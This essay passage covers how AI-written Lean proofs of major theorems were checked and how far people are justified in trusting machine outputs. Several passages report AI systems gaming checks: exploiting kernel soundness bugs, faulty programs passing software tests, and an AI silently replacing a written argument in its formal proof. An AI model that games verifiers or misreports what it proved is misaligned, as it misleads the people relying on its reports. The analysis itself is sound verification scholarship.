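The agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the statements it depended on. Such a check could in principle pass two theorems that each relied on the other. So Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. A tool called comparator confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one stated in a short reference file that used only Mathlib. An independent kernel called nanoda also accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the code too, after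 his own computer ran out of memory and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores.

In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says that he was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof, and that the formal proof "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. It was useful mainly as evidence that AI can formalise hard mathematics.

**The classification** stood to gain more from a formal check because hardly anyone could survey the published proof. The company Axiom Math announced that its system had proved the theorem in Lean. According to Xena, the formal statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code, in a file that imports more than 900 others.

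The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every number at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½. This function is closely connected to how the primes are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis, made with Claude's help and without an accompanying paper. Experts had spent months reading Wiles's proof long before Lean checked it, but confidence in this proof rested entirely on the software.

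Andrew Sutherland of MIT had most of the checks done within a day. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the exported proof takes up more than 61 gigabytes. The kernel nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and another kernel, con-leche, in just over three minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, two separate tools had compared its statement of the hypothesis with Mathlib's, and several kernels had accepted it.

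People could read the statement for themselves. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe how they brought the zeta function into Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Excluding 1 looks odd because mathematicians leave ζ undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ a value at 1.

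### Did the computer prove the right theorem?

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Writing a false statement in Lean by mistake is fairly harmless, because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it. Writing a true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. In OpenAI's release, 290 of the papers came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked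 Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

Even when the statement is right, the written proof can be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions to certain equations of fluid flow can "blow up" does not match the written one. An AI system that must produce code that compiles may replace a bad argument with a good one without reporting the change. The theorem is then proved, but anyone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may learn a faulty argument.

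Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate all mathematics faithfully. A mathematician can still check one particular statement if it is short enough to read.

Some formal statements depend on thousands of lines of code. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. To understand what Axiom's classification theorem states, a person would have to read 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit none of the regular families. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

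That argument sounds circular, but it is partly a good one. If a faulty definition of one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The formal statement would then be false, and nobody could have proved it. But the proof does not protect against definitions that are too broad. If the definition of one of the regular families accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be true and nearly worthless. A nearly worthless theorem is unlikely to have needed such a long proof, but a definition that was only slightly too broad might go unnoticed. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains far more machine-written definitions, but the theorem does not have this problem because none of them appear in its final statement.

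### The kernel, the axioms and the hardware

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. If the programmer of the toy kernel forgot to make rule 1 compare its two numbers, the kernel would accept 2 + 0 = 3 and, two lines later, 2 + 2 = 5. One such bug is enough to let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

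A hole like this came to light in Lean's kernel in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel converts certain definitions into a simpler form before checking them. The conversion dropped parameters that a definition did not use, so the kernel never checked them, and the "disproof" had an invalid expression in such a parameter. De Moura's team posted a fix an hour after receiving the report.

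The second kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. It checked the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmer had ported the relevant part from the official code. Checks that fail together add less assurance than the same number of independent checks, as Han calculated for language models, and copied code is a common reason they fail together.

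Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and compares storing proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down. Lean's release notes describe a bogus proof that both the official Lean kernel and nanoda accepted, which supports this view better than the Collatz case does. According to Lean (2026), nanoda does not have the bug that Kumar's Collatz proof exploited in the official kernel, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected that proof.

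These bugs came as a surprise, because kernels had a good record. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) says that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its entire release history. But for most of that time, the proofs came from mathematicians trying to prove true theorems, who were unlikely to hit a bug by accident. An AI system that tries many thousands of approaches and keeps whatever the kernel accepts is much more likely to find one. So the chance that a wrong proof gets through depends on who or what produced it, just as GPT-4o's faulty programs passed software tests far more often than a weaker model's did.

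de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one response. The new kernel con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, although a bug would have to affect this particular proof to do any harm. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, which, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, set theory cannot prove about itself unless it is inconsistent. And a fault in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause an error, so Lean's developers made a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language.

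Claude wrote con-leche, under close human supervision, and also helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who worries about this common origin can give more weight to nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have passed every check only if it exploited holes in all these kernels at once. That is very unlikely, particularly since people had spent the autumn looking for such holes.

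The axioms are easier to check because Lean can list those a theorem depends on. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis use only Lean's three standard axioms, all of which Mathlib also depends on. One of them, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without saying how. Mathematicians have used it for more than a century.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list is worth reading. The security company found that Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it gave different answers. When asked for one character from an extremely distant position in a text, the definition returned nothing, and the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed its usual blue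 ticks. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof had instructed it to accept the compiled code's result, and this appeared in the list as a fourth axiom.

Hardware is the least worrying thing left to trust. A stray electrical fault might flip a digit in one computer's memory, but it is unlikely to explain the result when dozens of people compile the same proof and get the same output file. A design flaw in a widely used chip, like the Pentium's division fault of 1994, could affect many machines at once, but it would have to make several differently written kernels accept the same invalid step.

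### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy over the four-colour theorem to people's wish to understand the proof, and thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge also expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. A reader can confirm any step in the Lean code, but will have trouble telling which steps contain the new ideas and which are detours.

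Understanding also has practical uses, because mathematicians who know why a theorem holds can often adapt the argument to prove other theorems. In Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the major intermediate results cover only the special cases that the proof needed. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that a badly done rush to formalise everything would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

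People can sometimes work out the explanation afterwards. AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but still restricts where the zeta function can be zero. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have unpacked that proof.

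## Is a reliable process enough to justify belief?

A proof assistant's kernel lets people accept a theorem without understanding its proof. Most machines have no comparable check on their answers, and often the best reason to believe an answer is that the machine is usually right. Many philosophers think this can be enough to justify belief. The objections to their view suggest that a person also needs evidence that the machine is reliable in cases like the present one, and that the machine's own answers cannot supply this evidence.

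### Goldman's theory

In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates this with Arthur, who has good grounds for two claims that together imply a third, but believes the third only because he wants it to be true. His belief is unjustified, even though he has grounds that could have justified it.

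Wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false beliefs, while eyesight, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman took this difference to explain why some beliefs are justified and others are not. His theory, process reliabilism, starts from the principle that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

Reasoning needs a second principle, since good reasoning from false assumptions can lead to false conclusions. Goldman asks only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads to true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs. A conclusion reached this way is justified if the beliefs it started from were justified. A calculator is similarly conditionally reliable, because it correctly multiplies the numbers someone types, even if they are the wrong numbers.

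The theory requires a reliable process to be right well over half the time, but doesn't specify how much more often. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the standard should rise with the stakes, and borrow a well-known example. You want to make a deposit on a Friday, but the bank has a long queue, so you decide to come back on Saturday because you remember that the bank opens then. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, your memory seems good enough to know the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, you ought to check the opening hours. By the same reasoning, a robot that maps radiation for the police must be right more often than a program that recommends films.

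Under Goldman's principle, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that the process that produced it is reliable. A child who sees a dog in the garden can be justified in believing it is there without knowing anything about eyesight. This makes the theory attractive for beliefs based on computer outputs, since few users understand how computers work. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification.

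### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, a view they call computational reliabilism. If people had to go through every step of a simulation before believing its result, nobody could justifiably believe the result of a large one.

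Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that a process is reliable, so it cannot explain why scientists put so much effort into showing it. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to give reasons for thinking that their simulation is reliable, and they describe four kinds of support.

Verification and validation come first. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether the equations describe the world well enough for the purpose. A program that calculates how far a bridge will sway could pass verification but fail validation if its equations leave out the wind.

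Robustness analysis compares differently built models. In 2010, Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy with two models. One represented individuals and their contacts, and the other divided the population into local groups linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both, although 5–10% more of the population fell ill in the second, which assumed that people within a group mix evenly. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to believe the predicted timing. But both models started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake in them could have shifted both peaks together, much as similar language models can share errors.

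A program's history of successes and failures includes the record of the techniques it uses as well as its own record. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup to stop an overdose. Programmers have since learned to avoid these mistakes, and a new machine that repeats them deserves less trust even before it has hurt anyone.

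Expert knowledge is the weakest support on its own, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Formanek still say that it matters more than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. This is uncomfortable, because it means that people have to rely most on the weakest support in fields where results are hardest to test.

Each support must itself be reliable. A simulation that depends on random numbers is unreliable if its generator produces a pattern, and whoever tests the generator has to trust the test. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

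In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to algorithms in general, including trained networks, and sorts the evidence into three groups: technical performance, such as accuracy and the handling of errors; how well the algorithm fits established science; and how its results fare in debate, trials and attempts at replication. One example is the system BenevolentAI, which used known links between drugs, genes and diseases to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and further tests followed. Durán counts this debate towards the system's reliability, although a trial of baricitinib mainly checks the result.

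Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals from their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, including about 730 of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954, which is the chance that it ranks a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's, though Durán treats it as the share of correct answers. Durán argues that this accuracy cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, because nothing connects the network to any theory of crime.

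That is a puzzling thing for a reliabilist to say, because if the network is right 95% of the time, Goldman's principle seems to justify believing it. A simpler reply is that the 95% figure covers the wrong range of cases. Suppose that 1% of a city's people are criminals, and that the network is right about 95% of them and 95% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others. It would still be right about 95% of the people, but only 16% of those it flagged would be criminals. Reliabilists therefore don't need a theory of crime to reject the network's flags, but they do need to explain why 16% is the relevant figure.

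### Reliable without knowing it

In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, with no accompanying image or feeling. The belief is true, and a reliable process produced it, but BonJour thinks Norman is not justified in holding it.

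In Keith Lehrer's version, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), a surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, accepts this without wondering why, and is right. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but does not know the temperature.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to the case of Norman. In one, which Goldman later suggested, people judge beliefs by mental lists of good and bad sources, compiled from experience. Clairvoyance resembles sources on the bad list, so people call Norman's belief unjustified even when a philosopher assures them that his power works. This may well explain the reaction, but it does not show that the reaction is correct. It also offers little help with a new machine, which is on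 neither list until someone has tested it.

Jack Lyons replies that reliability is enough only for the right kind of mental system, one that developed through learning and inborn constraints, as eyesight did. A power that Norman got from radioactive waste would not qualify, and presumably neither would Truetemp's implant. This reply does not help someone who reads an answer off a screen, because they must infer that the answer is true from the fact that the machine gave it.

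Computational reliabilism deals with the case of Norman by requiring reasons. A researcher who believed a simulation without any of the four supports would be in Norman's position. A reliable process is therefore not enough to justify belief. Schmidt and Blatt accept this, and describe the theory as a hybrid that requires both that the process is reliable and that someone can explain why they think it is reliable.

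Anyone deciding whether to use a machine can hardly avoid the extra requirement. Suppose a hospital can buy either of two programs that look for tumours in scans. One is reliable and the other is not, but nobody has tested either. The hospital has no more reason to buy the reliable program than the other, so it would choose correctly only by luck.

The opposite problem arises when someone has good reasons to trust an unreliable process. Suppose the hospital tests its program thoroughly, and then a faulty update ruins it overnight. The next morning, a doctor who has not heard about the update has the same reasons to trust the program as the day before. Under Goldman's simple principle, the beliefs the doctor then forms from its outputs are unjustified, although the doctor has done nothing wrong. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of people whom a demon deceives about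 everything they see. Some reliabilists answer that these people's beliefs are unjustified but still have something in their favour. The same answer seems right for the doctor, who is not to blame for relying on a poor source of information.

### Reliable at what?

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process has to be reliable. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to many types, which differ greatly in reliability. These types include seeing something, recognising a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window).

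The same problem arises for a program that reads scans. Suppose it has read 10,000 scans, 1,000 of them from a new type of scanner.

| Group of scans | Number | Read correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |
| Older scanners | 9,000 | 8,900 | 98.9% |
| New scanner | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| New scanner, patient lay still | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| New scanner, patient moved | 500 | 325 | 65% |

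Suppose a belief is justified when the process behind it is right at least 90% of the time, and unjustified otherwise. A doctor believes a program's verdict on a scan taken with a new scanner while the patient lay still. The program meets the 90% threshold across all scans, misses it on scans from the new scanner, and meets it on scans from that scanner where the patient lay still. Whether the doctor's belief is justified therefore depends on which group of scans we count. If we narrow the group to this one scan, the program's success rate is either 100% or zero. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, which would make the theory useless.

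The 97% also depends on the mix of scanners. If the new scanner came to produce half of the hospital's scans, the figure would drop to about 89%, even though the program had not changed.

Conee and Feldman say that a solution must follow a general rule, give plausible verdicts, and not bring in another theory of justification under a new name. A rule that recognised only the types "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence" would break the last condition. They argue that everyday types of process fail because they are too numerous and too broad. For example, a quick glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden but not to count its leaves. Scientific types also fail because the same brain event can be an electrochemical process, a visual process and an act of face recognition. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

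Michael Bishop replies that every plausible theory of justification has this problem. Anyone who defends a belief by pointing to the record of its source has to say why that record is the relevant one. *The specificity of the generality problem* (Conee, 2013) answers that process reliabilism has its own version of the problem. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) examines Juan Comesaña's proposal to define the process by the evidence on which the person bases the belief. On this proposal, if the doctor relies on the program's verdict and the facts that the scanner is new and the patient lay still, the relevant figure is 95%.

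The philosopher Hans Reichenbach faced the same difficulty in the theory of probability and recommended using the narrowest group for which there are good statistics. This is sensible advice for the doctor, but it makes the answer depend on which figures people have collected and what the doctor knows, as well as on how the program works. Conee and Feldman could fairly say that such a theory is about evidence more than reliability. A defender of Goldman's original theory cannot accept that, though someone who only wants to know whether to believe the scan can.

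Judging a process's reliability by the wrong group of cases can lead to expensive failures. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software included parts that had worked on every Ariane 4 flight but had no record on Ariane 5 flights. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity was too large for the format in which the software tried to store it.

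Durán advises suspending trust temporarily after such changes. If a face-recognition program has proved reliable only on uncovered faces, people should stop relying on it for masked ones. They can start again when the masks come off or when someone has tested an improved version.

The same work answers an objection that Humphreys raised in 2020, that a program may be right almost always but make a rare mistake so bad that people should no longer call it reliable. One of Durán's examples is NarxCare, a system that looks for misuse of prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman because it counted her pets' prescriptions, which were in her name. A single error hardly changes the system's overall accuracy, but this one showed that the system had been unreliable all along for people whose pets take medicine. Durán wants the people who use such systems to examine the most serious findings, for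 instance by looking at the patient's history. This amounts to checking the results where an error would do the most harm.

### Can a device's own answers show that it is reliable?

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and, since she can also see the reading, concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does this every day for a month, finds the gauge right every time, and infers that it is reliable.

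This is bootstrapping, and it is worthless because Roxanne has never looked in the tank. But if the gauge is reliable, each of her steps looks acceptable to a reliabilist. A reliable gauge produced her beliefs about the tank, reliable eyesight produced her beliefs about the gauge, and generalising from many cases is usually a reliable way to reason.

A reliabilist can reply that the procedure is unreliable because it would give every gauge a perfect record, even a broken one that always reads "full". In the formula for imperfect checks, a and b are both 1, so passing the test doesn't change the odds. This reply is right, but it brings back the generality problem. Bootstrapping with gauges in general is unreliable, but bootstrapping with reliable gauges always leads to the true conclusion that the gauge is reliable. The reliabilist has to explain why only the first description determines whether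 the belief is justified.

Computational reliabilism is better protected against bootstrapping, since it requires support from outside the algorithm, but a test can still involve bootstrapping without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital compares its scan-reading program with the doctors' final diagnoses, and the doctors saw the program's verdict before deciding. The program misreads 30 of 1,000 scans, and the doctors follow it in 20 of those cases. The hospital's records show only 10 errors, so the program appears to be right 99% of the time instead of 97%. To avoid this, someone has to establish the diagnoses without seeing the program's output.

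However, a device's answers can be evidence that it is unreliable. If the program finds a tumour in a scan on Monday and none in the same scan on Tuesday, one verdict is wrong. Durán also suggests running a program again after a serious error. If the error comes back in independent runs, it is probably due to a lasting fault rather than a random glitch.

### Does one need to see how the answer came about?

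Durán argues that a belief in a machine's output can be justified even if we can't see how the machine reached it. Many people think that a good record is not enough without this ability, which Durán calls transparency. One of his arguments is that justifying an output by pointing to the internal functions that produced it would be circular. Showing that the face-recognition network relied on the curve of someone's mouth, for example, would not justify calling that person a criminal.

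The example is convincing, but the charge of circularity goes too far. Someone who follows each step of a long multiplication has an excellent reason to believe the product, even though the same steps produced it, because they know independently that these steps lead to correct products. Nobody has such knowledge about mouths and crime. Seeing the steps helps only if one also knows how they relate to the truth.

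Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend the demand for explanations. They point out that it is unclear how many tests a network must pass, and how varied those tests must be. A change to an image that no person would notice can completely alter a network's answer. A network can also be right for the wrong reason, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. Schuster and Boge therefore want to know what a network responds to before they trust it.

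The explanations are unreliable too. Most methods for explaining a network produce a simplified picture of it, such as a map of the parts of an image that affected the answer, and usually nobody knows the correct explanation to compare it with. Schuster and Boge note that several methods can agree on an explanation and all be wrong. They propose first requiring each method to give consistent explanations in related cases. This requirement is sensible but, as they recognise, weak, because a method that always highlighted the middle of the image would meet it.

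A correct explanation of an accurate network may not show how the world works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) considers scientists who use such explanations to learn about the world. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Neither property requires the model to work the way the world does.

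A 2021 study trained networks to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations of the networks' outputs showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray. The explanations were correct, since swapping the markers between images from infected and uninfected patients changed the outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The two groups of images came from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

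Next, Oh and Jin imagine a misleading clue that holds at every hospital because staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on posture and a network that relies on the lungs would then give the same answers for every patient, so ordinary testing could not tell them apart. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position could distinguish them, but researchers would have to create it, for example by altering an existing image, and to do so they must already know which parts of the image show the disease.

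Finally, they remove the misleading clue and suppose that the model is always right. It could still work differently from the thing it predicts. A child who counts the blocks in a staircase with n steps adds 1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to n. A program can get the same total from n(n + 1)/2. The program predicts the child's answer perfectly, but a faithful explanation of the program would describe multiplying two numbers and halving the result, which the child doesn't do.

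Oh and Jin conclude that a model's accuracy and a faithful explanation of it do not together give knowledge of how a phenomenon works. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test against the world or against what they already know. This conclusion is compatible with reliabilism, because Oh and Jin agree that a reliable model can justify believing a prediction. A doctor may be justified in believing a network's diagnosis without being justified in believing that the features the network used are signs of the disease.

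Explanations are still useful for finding faults. Anyone who learned that the X-ray networks used the markers, and knew where the images came from, could have predicted trouble at other hospitals. But people can sometimes establish reliability without an explanation. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a set of radio telescopes around the world that work as one. Its data are so sparse that many images would fit them, and processing is slow, since the 2019 picture of a black hole used observations from 2017. Trained networks could speed up the processing. Doboszewski and Elder would trust them only where other methods independently check the results, and in those cases they see little need for an explanation. They are more worried about the simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which researchers do not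 fully understand. A network trained on those simulations could repeat their mistakes, even if researchers could explain how the network worked.

### Deferring to experts and to machines

Long before computers, people accepted answers from other people that they could not check. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think an expert has that evidence. He thought it is sometimes irrational for laypeople to insist on thinking for themselves, because their own judgement is more likely to be wrong than an expert's. Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

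Hardwig's layperson relies on people who have reasons, even if each of them has only some of the reasons. With a trained network, perhaps nobody has them, not even its developers. Relying on it is more like relying on a weather forecaster who has an excellent record but doesn't know how they do it. The record may be a good reason to believe the forecast. But a human expert can also notice that a case is unusual, answer questions about it and admit when it is beyond their expertise, and a user should not assume that a network will do the same.

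Experts often give probabilities instead of plain answers. In probability theory, to defer completely to an expert about a claim A is to follow this rule:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

P stands for the layperson's own probability. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and you defer to the forecaster, your own probability for rain becomes 70%. This rule concerns what you believe, so it is distinct from calibration, which is a fact about the forecaster's record. But if you know that the forecaster is well calibrated in cases like this one, and know nothing else relevant, you have a good reason to follow the rule.

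You should depart from an expert's stated confidence if you know that the expert is badly calibrated. If a program is 90% confident in its answers but only 70% of them turn out to be right, you should be 70% confident in such an answer. The same applies when the case belongs to a group in which the expert does worse, such as scans from a new scanner.

A person should also depart from the rule if they have relevant evidence that the expert lacks. Suppose a program that sees only the scan gives a 10% chance of a tumour (odds of 1 to 9). The doctor also has a blood test result that is six times as common in patients with a tumour as in those without one. If the scan and the blood test are independent apart from their connection with the tumour, the odds rise to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. If the program had already used the blood test, this would count the same evidence twice, and the doctor should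 stay at 10%. With a human expert, the doctor could more easily mention the blood test and adopt the expert's new probability. A program that accepts only images cannot take the blood test into account, so the doctor has to combine the test result with the program's probability.

If one expert gives a claim an 80% chance and another gives it 60%, nobody can adopt both probabilities. Taking the average, 70%, may be reasonable if the experts looked at the same evidence. But suppose both started at 50% and then saw independent evidence. The first expert's evidence favours the claim by 4 to 1 and the second's by 3 to 2. Together they favour it by 6 to 1, so the right probability is about 86%, higher than either expert's.

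Deferring to an expert about what to believe does not mean one should stop investigating. Kasparov could have trusted Deep Blue's evaluation and still tried the checks.

A feeling that the machine is wrong is a weaker reason to depart from its answer, and people can test how often that feeling is right. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans as "tumour" or "no tumour" and makes 30 mistakes. A doctor overrules it 40 times, correcting 15 mistakes and making 25 new ones. The final count is 40 mistakes, 10 more than the program would have made alone. The doctor would have helped only if more than half of the overruled verdicts had been wrong.

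In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) treat a record of a person and a machine doing better together than either does alone as evidence that their joint process is reliable. They add that such teams are hard to achieve, and that a team can beat both of its members and still be bad if both are bad. The comparison also requires knowing the correct answers, so a hospital can use it to check how well its doctors have overruled a program in the past, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether to overrule the program today.

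## How long a record of success is enough?

The rarer a machine's failures have to be, the longer the record it needs. A few hundred successes in a row can show that a machine fails less than about 1% of the time. No practical amount of testing can show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, which is the standard for some aircraft systems. Even the 1% claim holds only if future cases resemble past ones and somebody would have noticed a failure.

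### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%.

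Statisticians call this the rule of three. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred". Some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died after keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients can rule out only death rates above about 5%.

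A record that includes a failure can still establish reliability, but it takes more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs that learned by trial and error, calculates that establishing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 if there is one and 105 if there are two.

The 95% in the rule of three means that a program with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing 300 trials. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a program that has passed is better than that. Suppose 1,000 programs take the test, and 900 of them fail 1% of the time while the other 100 never fail. About 44 of the 900 will pass, along with all of the 100, so 31% of the programs that pass have the higher failure rate. What one can conclude from a pass depends, as with any imperfect check, on what one knew beforehand.

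The upper limit is also not an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose 5 of 1,000 patients have died from an established operation, and none of 60 from a new one. Comparing the established operation's death rate of 0.5% with the new one's upper limit of 5% makes the new operation look ten times as dangerous, although no one has died from it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against such comparisons. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends including what doctors already know in the estimate, for instance about similar operations, and being "candid" rather than conservative.

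### Failures too rare to test for

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour. If the rate is λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. To support a claim of less than one failure per billion hours, a machine would have to run without failing for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

US aviation rules set this limit for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, although the official figure excluded software faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the limit is not too strict. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

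Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, consider testing many copies of a system at once. If the system exactly met their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

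Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone with no prior opinion should expect after a period without failures. Under their assumptions, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99% chance of lasting the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of lasting the next thousand. Anyone confident that it will last a million hours must have got nearly all of that confidence from something other than the test.

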